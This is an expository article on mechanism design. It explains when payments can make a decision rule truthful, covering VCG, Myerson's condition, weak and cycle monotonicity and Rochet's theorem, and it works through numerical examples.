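# Cycle monotonicity, weak monotonicity and Roberts' theorem: which decision rules can be made truthful with payments

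## Reports, payments and truthful rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to make collective decisions that depend on information only the participants have. When a town picks a site for a bridge or a seller picks a buyer, the best choice depends on how much each person values the options. The designer cannot observe these values, and someone who knows how the decision works may do better by exaggerating or understating them. However, the designer can write the rules and attach payments to the outcome. Cycle monotonicity, weak monotonicity and Roberts' theorem all bear on which decision rules can be combined with payments so that no one gains by lying.

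### The model

A group must choose one alternative from a finite set $A$. Each member of the group, called an agent, has a valuation, which lists the money value $v_i(a)$ of each alternative $a$ to agent $i$. The agent knows this valuation, but the designer knows only the agent's domain $V_i$, the set of valuations the agent could have. If the group chooses $a$ and agent $i$ pays $p$, the agent's utility is $v_i(a) - p$, a form economists call quasi-linear. A negative $p$ means the agent receives money.

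Quasi-linearity makes money a common measure of value, but it rules out some reasonable preferences. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) describes a voter who would pay \$22 to have option B instead of C, and \$32 to have A instead of B, but only \$50 to have A instead of C. The total is less than \$54 because spending \$22 to get from C to B leaves less money for the step from B to A. No single list of values can record such preferences, so the theory ignores these wealth effects. This is easiest to accept when the stakes are small compared with what people own.

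A direct mechanism asks every agent to report a valuation and then applies two rules. The allocation rule $f$ turns the reports into an alternative, and the payment rule $p_i$ turns them into a charge for each agent $i$. Write $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. The mechanism is truthful if

$$v_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(f(v_i', v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every true valuation $v_i$, every possible lie $v_i'$ and every set of reports $v_{-i}$ by the others. The last of these quantifiers makes the condition demanding. Honesty has to be a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever the others report, so an agent needs no theory about the others in order to decide what to do. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, point out that this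 amounts to making honesty optimal on average under every possible belief about the other agents.

We can consider only direct mechanisms without losing generality. Suppose some procedure, perhaps with several rounds of bidding, gives every agent a dominant strategy. The designer can build a direct mechanism that asks agents for their valuations and then plays each agent's dominant strategy for them. Lying would only make the mechanism play a different strategy in the original procedure, which cannot help the agent because the strategy for their true valuation is dominant. This argument is called the revelation principle.

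An auction of one item shows that the same allocation rule can be truthful with some payments and not with others. Suppose the item goes to the highest bidder. If the winner pays nothing, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays the winning bid, bidding one's true value never brings a gain, so bidders bid less. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid. This makes the auction truthful, because bidding below the true value cannot lower the price and can only miss a purchase worth making, while bidding above it wins extra auctions only at prices above what the item is worth to the bidder.

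An allocation rule is implementable if at least one payment rule makes it truthful. For example, "give the item to the highest bidder" is implementable because the payments in Vickrey's auction make it truthful. To show from this definition alone that a rule $f$ is not implementable, a designer would have to rule out every possible payment rule. Can one tell from the allocation rule alone whether suitable payments exist? The question appears in nearly that form in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023), which studies the assignment of tasks to machines. In that problem, the quality of a mechanism depends only on its allocation, and the payments serve only to make it truthful.

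Without payments, if agents can report only rankings, every ranking is possible and the rule can reach at least three alternatives, then only dictatorships are truthful, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Allowing payments is one way to make other rules truthful.

### Each agent faces a price list

In a truthful mechanism, agent $i$'s charge can depend only on the chosen alternative and the others' reports. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, two different reports by agent $i$ led to the same alternative but different charges. If agent $i$'s true valuation were the one with the higher charge, the agent would send the other report and get the same alternative for less. The others' reports therefore determine a price $p_a$ for each alternative $a$ that agent $i$ can bring about.

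The mechanism must also choose an alternative from that list that maximizes the agent's $v_i(a) - p_a$. If another available alternative gave the agent more, the agent would send whichever report produces it. The computer scientist Noam Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that these two properties are sufficient as well as necessary. Because the agent's report does not change the prices, a lie can only lead to another alternative on the same list, and a truthful report already leads to the best one.

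In Vickrey's auction, each bidder can lose and pay nothing, or win and pay the highest rival bid. No payments can make the rule "give the item to the lowest bidder" truthful. With the rival bids fixed, a bidder might win with a value of 2 and lose with a value of 9, and the surcharge for winning would be the same in both cases. It would have to be at most 2, or the bidder with the lower value would rather lose, and at least 9, or the bidder with the higher value would rather win.

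That argument could look at one bidder alone because the others' reports affect agent $i$ only by determining the price list. Most of the theory therefore fixes $v_{-i}$ and studies a single agent facing a function from reports to alternatives. A rule is implementable when this one-agent problem has a solution for every agent and every $v_{-i}$. Having several agents still adds a difficulty, because the group chooses only one alternative, and it must be every agent's best buy on their own price list.

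### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The rule that chooses the alternative with the highest total value can always be made truthful by charging each agent the loss its presence causes the others. That loss is the highest total value the others could have had without the agent, minus their total value from the chosen alternative. This is the usual form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

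In an example with two agents and three alternatives, agent 1 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(10, 6, 0)$ and agent 2 values them at $(0, 5, 8)$.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2's value | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | **11** | 8 |
| Price to agent 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1's value minus price | 2 | **3** | 0 |
| Price to agent 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Agent 2's value minus price | 0 | **1** | −2 |

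The highest total is 11, so the mechanism chooses $y$. Without agent 1, the mechanism would choose $z$, which is worth 8 to agent 2. Agent 2 values $y$ at 5, so agent 1 pays $8 - 5 = 3$. Without agent 2, the mechanism would choose $x$, which is worth 10 to agent 1. Agent 1 values $y$ at 6, so agent 2 pays $10 - 6 = 4$.

Agent 1 values $x$ more than $y$ and can get $x$ by reporting $(12, 6, 0)$, which raises the total for $x$ to 12. But the price of $x$ is 8, so agent 1 ends up with $10 - 8 = 2$ instead of 3.

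The table also shows the general proof. In every column, agent 1's value minus price is the total minus 8, and agent 2's is the total minus 10. Each agent pays a constant it cannot influence, minus the other agents' total value for the chosen alternative, so its utility is the group's total value minus that constant. If an agent reports its true values, the alternative that maximizes the group's total value therefore also maximizes that agent's utility.

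Three people reached this idea while working on different problems. Vickrey's general scheme covered a market with several buyers and sellers. Edward Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, wanted to stop people from understating their demand for goods that everyone shares. Tideman and Tullock, who set out to explain Clarke's charge to a wider audience, called it "bizarre". Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a conglomerate whose division managers might send false information to the head office. He showed that paying each manager the expected profits of the other divisions, less a constant, removes the reason to do so.

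The guarantee covers only one agent lying at a time, so two agents can gain by lying together. If agent 1 reports $(10, 10, 0)$ and agent 2 reports $(0, 8, 8)$, the mechanism still chooses $y$ and neither pays anything. Refunding the payments to the agents would also break the guarantee. Suppose they split the 7 units collected equally. Agent 1 could then report $(10.9, 6, 0)$, which leaves the choice at $y$ and its own charge at 3 but raises agent 2's charge from 4 to 4.9, and agent 1 would receive half of the increase. This is why Tideman and Tullock say that the proceeds must be wasted or given to outsiders, although they add that with more than a hundred or so voters an equal split would distort incentives very little.

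### Why want any other rule

VCG can raise little or no money. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and three citizens value it at 6 each. Any two of their values are enough to justify building it, so no single report changes the decision and nobody pays anything. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, list low or zero revenue among the weaknesses of a mechanism that academics like but few people use. The designer may even lose money in a market. If a seller values an item at 0.3 and a buyer values it at 0.8, VCG charges the buyer 0.3 and pays the seller 0.8.

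A seller can barely raise revenue by changing the payments while keeping the allocation rule. The seller can raise every price on an agent's list by an amount that depends only on the others' reports, like an entry fee. Nisan shows that this kind of adjustment is the only one possible on a connected domain, one that does not fall into separate pieces. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, had already proved a similar result for the rule that maximises total value. Entry fees drive away people who expect to gain less than the fee, so a seller who wants more revenue has to change who gets what. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Vickrey's auction earns $1/3$ on average. If the seller refuses to sell below $1/2$, the average rises to $5/12$, but the item sometimes goes unsold although somebody wants it.

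Other designers have aims besides maximizing total value. A council choosing a site may want to maximize the value to the person who likes the choice least, and someone assigning jobs to machines may want the last job to finish as early as possible.

VCG can also be hard to compute. In an auction of many different items, bidders may care about combinations, and 30 items make more than a billion bundles. Finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-complete in many such problems, so in practice no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Fast algorithms often get close to the maximum, but using one in VCG can destroy truthfulness. Suppose that a fast algorithm chooses $x$ in the example above, with a total of 10 instead of 11. Agent 1 then pays 8 and keeps 2. If some false report would make the algorithm choose $y$, agent 1 would pay 3 and keep 3, and so has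 a reason to lie. The approximation is a different allocation rule, and whether any payments make it truthful has to be determined separately.

### Lotteries

The rules so far have been deterministic, so the reports determine the alternative. A randomised rule maps the reports to a lottery over alternatives, and an agent values a lottery at its expected value. A randomised mechanism is truthful in expectation if truthful reporting maximises each agent's expected utility. It is universally truthful if truthful reporting is still best for an agent who knows the outcome of the mechanism's random choices in advance.

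Consider one bidder, with a value between 0 and 1, and a rule that awards the item with probability equal to the reported value $r$. The seller can do this by secretly drawing a number $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and awarding the item whenever $r \ge c$. If the winner pays $c$, then $c$ acts as a fixed price, and truthful reporting is best even for a bidder who has seen it. This version is called universally truthful. If the winner pays $r/2$ instead, the expected payment is still $r^2/2$, and a bidder with value $v$ still does best on average by reporting $r = v$. This version is truthful only in expectation, because a bidder who learned $c$ could report exactly $c$ and win at the lowest possible price. The difference matters if bidders might learn $c$ or if they dislike risk.

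### Kinds of domain

How hard it is to recognise an implementable rule depends mainly on which valuations an agent could have. In a single-item auction, losing is worth zero, so one number, the value of winning, describes a bidder. The domain of valuations is therefore one-dimensional. A domain can be one-dimensional even when there are many alternatives. A company buying a route through a communication network may have thousands of paths to choose from, but the owner of one link cares only whether the chosen path uses that link, so one cost describes the owner completely. Many different rules are implementable on one-dimensional domains, including the rule that maximises the lowest value.

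Choosing a site for a public project is at the other extreme, because a citizen may love or hate any site and their value for one reveals nothing about their value for another. If a citizen's values can be any list of real numbers, the domain is unrestricted. By Roberts' theorem, if the rule can choose among at least three alternatives on this domain, it is truthful only if it is an affine maximiser, which is a weighted version of VCG. A yes-or-no decision about one bridge is again one-dimensional, because it has two alternatives and only the difference between their values matters.

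Auctions of several items fall between domains where one number determines all of a bidder's values and domains where the values can be anything. A bidder for a left shoe and a right shoe has separate values for each shoe and for the pair, and none of them determines the others. But the pair is worth at least as much as either shoe if the bidder can throw one away, and a bidder who cares only about their own purchases is indifferent to how the other items are divided. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan's *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* uses these auctions as its leading example of a restricted domain. Bikhchandani and colleagues classify domains by the rankings of outcomes that everyone knows in advance. Bundles have a partial order, since adding items to a bundle never makes it worse, while quantities of identical units have a complete order.

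Two conditions on the allocation rule alone help determine whether payments can make it truthful. Weak monotonicity compares pairs of reports by one agent, and is necessary on every domain but sufficient only on some. Cycle monotonicity applies to cycles of reports, and is necessary and sufficient on every domain.

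## Weak monotonicity: comparing two reports

The easiest case is a bidder for one item, because a single condition on the allocation rule determines whether it is implementable, meaning that some payments make truthful reporting optimal. With everyone else's reports fixed, let $x(v)$ be the bidder's chance of winning after reporting the value $v$, and let $p(v)$ be the expected payment. In Vickrey's auction $x(v)$ is always 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the rule uses a lottery. Myerson (1981) showed in *Optimal Auction Design* that the rule is implementable exactly when $x(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises.

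Myerson wanted to find the auction that earns a seller the most. He didn't require honesty to be a dominant strategy, only to be best on average, given a bidder's beliefs about the others' values, when the others are honest too. The chance of winning in his theorem is therefore an average over the rivals' possible values. If honesty has to be a dominant strategy, the chance of winning must not fall as the bidder's own report rises, for any fixed set of rival reports. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that simple changes to Myerson's proof give this version.

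### One number

Take two possible values $v < w$. A bidder with value $v$ must not gain by reporting $w$, and a bidder with value $w$ must not gain by reporting $v$:

$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \ge v\,x(w) - p(w), \qquad w\,x(w) - p(w) \ge w\,x(v) - p(v).$$

Rearranging gives limits on the extra payment for the higher report:

$$v\,[x(w) - x(v)] \;\le\; p(w) - p(v) \;\le\; w\,[x(w) - x(v)].$$

If the chance of winning fell from $v$ to $w$, the bracket would be negative, and the upper limit would lie below the lower one. No payment could satisfy both limits, so $x$ cannot fall.

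The same limits determine the payments. When $w$ is only slightly above $v$, they nearly coincide, and the bidder has to pay about $v$ times the increase in the chance of winning. If a bidder with value 0 pays nothing, adding up these small payments gives

$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(s)\,ds.$$

On a graph of the chance of winning against the value, what the bidder's chance of winning is worth to them is the area of a rectangle, $v\,x(v)$. The part of the rectangle under the curve is what the bidder keeps on average, and the rest is the payment.

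In the earlier lottery example, the rule is $x(v) = v$ for values between 0 and 1. A bidder with value 0.6 wins with probability 0.6, which is worth $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ to them. The area under the curve up to 0.6 is $0.18$, so the payment is $0.36 - 0.18 = 0.18$, which matches the earlier formula $v^2/2$. The bidder's expected gain from reporting truthfully is therefore also $0.18$. Reporting 0.7 would raise the chance of winning to 0.7 and the payment to 0.245, for a gain of $0.42 - 0.245 = 0.175$. Reporting 0.5 would give $0.30 - 0.125 = 0.175$. Either misreport lowers the bidder's expected gain by 0.005.

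These payments work for any rule whose curve never falls. The price of each small increase in the chance of winning is the value at which the curve reaches it. A bidder who overstates their value buys extra chances at prices above their true value, and a bidder who understates it gives up chances priced below their true value. In Vickrey's auction the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid, so the winner pays that bid.

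These are the only possible payments, apart from a fixed fee. Textbooks have long said so, but Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, found gaps in the usual proofs. Those proofs write the payment as the integral of $s\,x'(s)$, where $x'$ is the slope of the curve. If a seller offers an item at a fixed price of $1/2$, the curve is flat except for one jump, so the integral is 0 although the winner pays $1/2$. Apt and Heering's proof doesn't use $x'$. They show that the difference between any two payment rules for the same curve is continuous, and has zero slope wherever the curve is continuous. If the curve has only isolated jumps, the difference must therefore be constant. For curves with more complicated jumps, they reach the same conclusion using a deeper theorem about real functions.

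### Many alternatives

An agent who cares about several sites or bundles has several values, and one may rise while another falls. It is then unclear what it would mean for the chosen alternative not to fall. Comparing two reports still works, though. With the others' reports fixed, suppose that the rule chooses $a$ when the agent reports $v$ and $b$ when the agent reports $w$, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the prices on the agent's list. Honesty requires

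$$v(a) - p_a \ge v(b) - p_b, \qquad w(b) - p_b \ge w(a) - p_a.$$

Adding the two inequalities puts $p_a + p_b$ on both sides, so the payments cancel:

$$v(a) + w(b) \ge v(b) + w(a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad w(b) - w(a) \ge v(b) - v(a).$$

An allocation rule is weakly monotone if, whenever a change in one agent's report moves the choice from $a$ to $b$ while the others' reports stay fixed, the agent's reported value for $b$ minus its reported value for $a$ is at least as large after the change as before. This condition is necessary for truthfulness and involves only the allocation rule.

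Weak monotonicity depends only on differences between values. Suppose an agent's values for $(a, b)$ drop from $(10, 4)$ to $(5, 1)$. The rule may switch from $a$ to $b$ because the advantage of $a$ has shrunk from 6 to 4, even though $b$ has become less valuable and the agent still values $a$ more. The payments must offset the remaining advantage of $a$. If $a$ costs 5 more than $b$, the agent prefers $a$ before the change and $b$ after it.

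In general, the two honesty constraints require

$$v(b) - v(a) \;\le\; p_b - p_a \;\le\; w(b) - w(a),$$

and weak monotonicity means that this interval is never empty. Another way to read the condition is to imagine two people with valuations $v$ and $w$, one of whom must get $a$ and the other $b$. Under a weakly monotone rule, the person with valuation $v$ gets $a$ and the person with valuation $w$ gets $b$, and swapping them would never raise their total value.

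For auctions of identical units, Bikhchandani and colleagues state the condition in terms of the additional units a bidder gets. If a bidder gets one unit after report A and three after report B, the second and third units together must be worth at least as much under B as under A. For example, suppose a bidder reports values of $(10, 5, 2)$ for successive units and gets one. The rule may give the same bidder three units after a report of $(6, 5, 3)$, because the last two are worth 8 instead of 7. The first unit's value fell by 4, but this doesn't matter because the bidder gets that unit in either case.

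### The inner product

A more compact form treats outcomes as vectors. Let $f(v)$ be a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen alternative and 0 everywhere else, so that the agent's value for the outcome is the inner product $f(v)\cdot v$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The inequality then becomes

$$(f(v) - f(w)) \cdot (v - w) \ge 0.$$

In the example above, $f(v) - f(w) = (1, -1)$ and $v - w = (5, 3)$, so the inner product is 2. If the rule is randomised, $f(v)$ lists the probability of each alternative, and the same derivation shows that the condition is still necessary for truthfulness in expectation.

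With one item, the alternatives are winning and losing, and losing is worth zero. The two valuations are $(v, 0)$ and $(w, 0)$, so the second entry contributes nothing and the condition becomes

$$(x(v) - x(w))(v - w) \ge 0.$$

The chance of winning and the value can never move in opposite directions, which is Myerson's condition.

Some papers write the inequality the other way round because their agents report costs. In scheduling problems the agents are machines, and machine $i$ reports the time $t_{ij}$ it needs for each task $j$. A machine's value for a set of tasks is minus the total time they take. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* and *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) both therefore state weak monotonicity as

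$$\sum_j (a_{ij}(t') - a_{ij}(t))\,(t'_{ij} - t_{ij}) \le 0,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if machine $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $t$ and $t'$ differ only in machine $i$'s report. Suppose a machine needs 3 hours for one task and 5 for another, and gets only the 3-hour task. If its times drop to 2 and 1, the rule may give it only the other task, since the sum is $1 - 4 = -3$. If its times drop to 1 and 4, the same switch would make the sum $2 - 1 = 1$ and break the condition. The machine became faster at both tasks, but it improved more at the one it would lose.

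In consumer theory, the inequality with this sign is called the law of demand. When prices change, the sum over goods of the change in price times the change in quantity bought is never positive. *A characterization of combinatorial demand* (2016) uses this link to treat a consumer's demand for bundles as a monotone function of prices.

### One agent at a time

Weak monotonicity restricts what can happen when a single agent's report changes, but it allows surprising results when several reports change together. The *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) describes two agents who can each receive a service. Each agent's price is twice the other's reported value minus 10, and an agent gets the service whenever their value exceeds the price. Neither agent can affect their own price, so the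 mechanism is truthful. If both values are 9, both prices are 8 and both agents get the service, but if both values rise to 11, both prices rise to 12 and neither agent gets it.

Both agents' values for the service rose and both lost it, yet weak monotonicity holds. If only agent 1's value rises from 9 to 11, agent 1 keeps the service and agent 2's price rises to 12, so agent 2 loses the service. Agent 2's report did not change, so weak monotonicity does not apply to this loss. Positive association of differences, the condition that Roberts' theorem uses, allows all reports to change at once.

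### Refuting a rule

Because the payments have dropped out, one pair of reports can show that a rule is not implementable. Bikhchandani and colleagues use such a pair to rule out the max–min rule, which economists often call Rawlsian. This rule chooses the alternative that gives the worst-off agent the highest value. In their example, two agents each get one of two objects, $a$ and $b$. Agent 2 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2.

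| Agent 1's values for $(a, b)$ | Lower value if 1 gets $a$ and 2 gets $b$ | Lower value if 1 gets $b$ and 2 gets $a$ | Agent 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 10)$ | **2** | 1 | $a$ |
| $(0.5, 2)$ | 0.5 | **1** | $b$ |

When agent 1's values change from $(4, 10)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, agent 1 moves from $a$ to $b$ even though its advantage for $b$ over $a$ falls from 6 to 1.5. This violates weak monotonicity.

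The contradiction also appears in the prices. Suppose agent 1 must pay some surcharge for getting $b$ instead of $a$. If the surcharge is below 6, an agent with values $(4, 10)$ gains by reporting $(0.5, 2)$ and taking $b$. If it is above 1.5, an agent with values $(0.5, 2)$ gains by reporting $(4, 10)$ and taking $a$. Every surcharge is below 6 or above 1.5, so none makes the rule truthful. The rule favours agents who seem badly off, and a surcharge high enough to stop a well-off agent from pretending to be badly off would also make the badly off agent prefer $a$.

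The argument works on any domain that contains both of these valuations for agent 1 and the valuation $(1, 2)$ for agent 2. It does not apply on a one-dimensional domain where each agent either wins or loses. On such a domain, raising an agent's value for winning can raise the minimum value only of alternatives in which that agent wins, so a winner who reports a higher value still wins and max–min is implementable.

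Two reports are easy to compare, but a pair that violates weak monotonicity may be hard to find. Bidders often cannot see how an auction computes its results. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study how many times an outsider would have to run such a mechanism to test whether it is truthful. To test the allocation rule, they raise one bid, keep the others fixed and check whether that bidder ever gets less. If at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the allocations of a mechanism with $n$ bidders would have to change to make it truthful, about $n/\epsilon$ runs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to detect this, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. Ruling out even a single violation takes many more runs. The number grows like $2^n$ even when each bidder has just two possible bids. In practice, then, an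 outsider could show that a mechanism is nearly truthful, but not that it is exactly truthful.

### Monotonicity in voting theory

"Monotonicity" means something different in work on voting and on designing institutions without payments. Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, asked which rules a designer can carry out through a game in which every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. A rule is monotonic in Maskin's sense if it keeps choosing an alternative whenever that alternative has not fallen, relative to any other, in anyone's ranking. The condition is necessary because, if the equilibrium outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking, nobody gains a new reason to deviate, so the old equilibrium survives and the rule must still choose its outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom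 (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that a monotonic rule can depend only on rankings, not on how strongly people feel.

The rule that maximises total value satisfies weak monotonicity but violates Maskin's condition. In the earlier VCG example, the choice moves from $y$ to $x$ when agent 1's report changes from $(10, 6, 0)$ to $(12, 6, 0)$. Maskin's condition rules out this switch because nobody's ranking has changed, while weak monotonicity allows it because agent 1's advantage for $x$ over $y$ has risen from 4 to 6.

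Nisan defines a monotonicity condition for voting that is closer to the one with payments. If one voter's change of ranking moves the choice from $a$ to $b$, the voter must have preferred $a$ before the change and $b$ after it. He shows that this is equivalent to truthfulness when there is no money. The condition requires $v(b) - v(a)$ to be at most 0 and $w(b) - w(a)$ to be at least 0, so the price interval always contains a surcharge of zero, whereas weak monotonicity only requires the interval to contain some surcharge.

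### Is the condition enough?

For a rule with only two alternatives, weak monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary, whatever the domain. Such a rule needs only one surcharge, for $b$ over $a$. Each report that leads to $a$ sets a minimum for the surcharge and each report that leads to $b$ sets a maximum. Weak monotonicity ensures that no minimum exceeds any maximum, so some surcharge satisfies them all.

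With three alternatives, the surcharge for $b$ over $a$ plus the surcharge for $c$ over $b$ must also equal the surcharge for $c$ over $a$. Weak monotonicity checks each surcharge separately, and Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three valuations in which every pair passes but no payments make the rule truthful. With only three possible valuations, there are very few pairs to check. A larger domain contains more pairs, so fewer rules pass, and the question is how large a domain has to be before every rule that passes is implementable. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) describes the search for domains on which weak monotonicity is sufficient as a central line of research.

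## Cycle monotonicity: the condition that works on every domain

Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which every pair of reports satisfies weak monotonicity but no payments make the rule truthful. The rule chooses the alternative whose value is in bold.

| Alternative | Value under $V_1$ | Value under $V_2$ | Value under $V_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 55 | **60** | 40 |
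| $a_3$ | 70 | 85 | **75** |

Every pair of reports satisfies weak monotonicity. The advantage of $a_2$ over $a_1$ is 55 under $V_1$ and 60 under $V_2$, so the surcharge for $a_2$ over $a_1$ can be from 55 to 60. The advantage of $a_3$ over $a_2$ is 25 under $V_2$ and 35 under $V_3$, so the surcharge for $a_3$ over $a_2$ can be from 25 to 35. The advantage of $a_3$ over $a_1$ is 70 under $V_1$ and 75 under $V_3$, so the surcharge for $a_3$ over $a_1$ can be from 70 to 75.

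These three ranges are incompatible. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the prices of the alternatives. An agent with valuation $V_1$ takes $a_2$ unless $p_2 - p_1 \ge 55$, and an agent with valuation $V_2$ takes $a_3$ unless $p_3 - p_2 \ge 25$. Together, these two inequalities require $p_3 - p_1 \ge 80$. But an agent with valuation $V_3$ takes $a_1$ unless $p_3 - p_1 \le 75$.

The problem can also be seen without prices. Suppose three people have these valuations and each holds the alternative that the rule chooses for them. Their total value is $0 + 60 + 75 = 135$. If any two of them swap, the total falls. But if the first person takes $a_2$, the second takes $a_3$ and the third takes $a_1$, the total rises to $55 + 85 + 0 = 140$. No prices can keep everyone content with an assignment when a reshuffle would raise the total value. If each person liked their own alternative, at its price, at least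 as much as the one they would get in the reshuffle, the prices would cancel when the three comparisons were added, so the total could not rise.

### A graph of payment limits

Every honesty constraint limits the difference between two payments. An agent with valuation $v$ will not report $w$ if

$$p(v) - p(w) \;\le\; v(f(v)) - v(f(w)).$$

Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, turn these constraints into a graph. It has one node for each valuation in the domain and an arrow from every node to every other. The arrow from $w$ to $v$ has length

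$$\ell(w,v) = v(f(v)) - v(f(w)),$$

which is the most by which the payment for reporting $v$ may exceed the payment for reporting $w$. If the length is negative, the payment for $v$ must be lower than the payment for $w$ by at least that amount. These are the arrows in the example:

| Pair | Length one way | Length the other way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ and $V_2$ | $V_1 \to V_2$: 60 | $V_2 \to V_1$: −55 | 5 |
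| $V_2$ and $V_3$ | $V_2 \to V_3$: 35 | $V_3 \to V_2$: −25 | 10 |
| $V_1$ and $V_3$ | $V_1 \to V_3$: 75 | $V_3 \to V_1$: −70 | 5 |

Limits add up along a path. The payment for $V_3$ can be at most 75 above the payment for $V_1$, and the payment for $V_2$ must be at least 25 below the payment for $V_3$, so the payment for $V_2$ can be at most 50 above the payment for $V_1$. But the arrow from $V_2$ back to $V_1$ requires a gap of at least 55. The cycle $V_1 \to V_3 \to V_2 \to V_1$ therefore has length $75 - 25 - 55 = -5$, which would mean that the payment for $V_1$ is at least 5 lower than itself. The cycle in the opposite direction has length $60 + 35 - 70 = 25$ and gives no contradiction.

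Weak monotonicity requires every round trip between two nodes to have a length of at least zero. Cycle monotonicity requires the same of every finite cycle. For any valuations $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in the domain, with $v_{k+1} = v_1$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[\, v_{j+1}(f(v_{j+1})) - v_{j+1}(f(v_j)) \,\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

A rule can fail only on long cycles. Suppose four people sit around a table, and each values their own dish at 3, the dish on their left at 4 and the other two at 0. If all four pass their dishes to the right, the total value rises from 12 to 16. If only two or three of them exchange dishes, at least one gets a dish worth 0, and the total falls. A rule that chose each person's own dish when that person's valuation was reported would pass every test on two or three of these reports but fail the test on all four. Larger tables, with suitable values, give rules that fail only on longer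 cycles.

If a rule has only $K$ alternatives, it is enough to check cycles with at most $K$ arrows. The length of an arrow from $w$ depends on $w$ only through the alternative the rule chooses at $w$. A cycle through two valuations with the same chosen alternative therefore splits into two cycles with fewer arrows and the same total length. If the original cycle has negative length, so does at least one of the two.

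For this reason Gui and colleagues mostly work with a smaller graph that has one node for each alternative. The arrow from $a$ to $b$ has length

$$\ell(a,b) = \inf\{\, v(b) - v(a) : f(v) = b \,\},$$

where the infimum is the greatest lower bound, the minimum if there is one. This is the smallest advantage of $b$ over $a$ among the valuations that lead to $b$, and it limits how far the price of $b$ may exceed the price of $a$. A negative cycle exists in one graph exactly when it exists in the other.

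### Rochet's theorem

Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that a decision rule is implementable if and only if there are no negative cycles. The word "rationalizability" reflects an analogy with revealed preference theory, the study of whether a person's observed choices could come from maximising some utility.

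Fix the other agents' reports, and let $D$ be any set of valuations over any set of alternatives. By Rochet's theorem, some payments make $f$ truthful on $D$ if and only if no finite cycle of valuations in $D$ has negative length. With several agents, this condition must hold for each agent and every combination of the others' reports.

The condition is necessary. If the payments $p$ make $f$ truthful, every arrow satisfies $p(v) - p(w) \le \ell(w,v)$. When we add these inequalities around a cycle, each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left sides sum to zero and the length of the cycle is at least zero.

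To prove that the condition is sufficient, one has to construct payments. Choose any valuation $v_0$ as a starting point, and let

$$p(v) = \inf\{\, \text{length of a path from } v_0 \text{ to } v \,\},$$

where the infimum covers all finite paths, with any number of stops.

This definition makes sense only if the infimum is finite. It is at most $\ell(v_0, v)$, because the direct arrow is one of the paths. It is at least $-\ell(v, v_0)$, because any path from $v_0$ to $v$ forms a cycle when followed by the arrow back to $v_0$, and by cycle monotonicity that cycle has length at least zero. In the example with three valuations, the infimum is not finite, because each trip around the cycle $V_1 \to V_3 \to V_2 \to V_1$ shortens a path by another 5.

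It remains to check honesty. Take any path from $v_0$ to $w$ and add the arrow from $w$ to $v$. The result is a path from $v_0$ to $v$, so $p(v) \le p(w) + \ell(w,v)$. Writing out $\ell(w,v)$ and rearranging gives

$$v(f(v)) - p(v) \;\ge\; v(f(w)) - p(w),$$

so an agent with valuation $v$ does not gain by reporting $w$. This completes the proof.

These payments also form a price list, as truthfulness requires. If $v$ and $w$ lead to the same alternative, the arrows between them have length zero in both directions, so $p(v) = p(w)$.

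On an infinite domain there may be no shortest path, so the definition uses an infimum. In the earlier lottery, a bidder who reports $v$ wins with probability $v$, and the arrow from a report $s$ to a higher report $t$ has length $t(t - s)$. For a bidder with value 0.6, the direct path from 0 has length $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. A stop at 0.3 reduces this to $0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27$, and ten equal steps reduce it to 0.198. As the number of equal steps grows, the length keeps falling and approaches 0.18 without reaching it. This limit is the payment $v^2/2$ that Myerson's formula gives.

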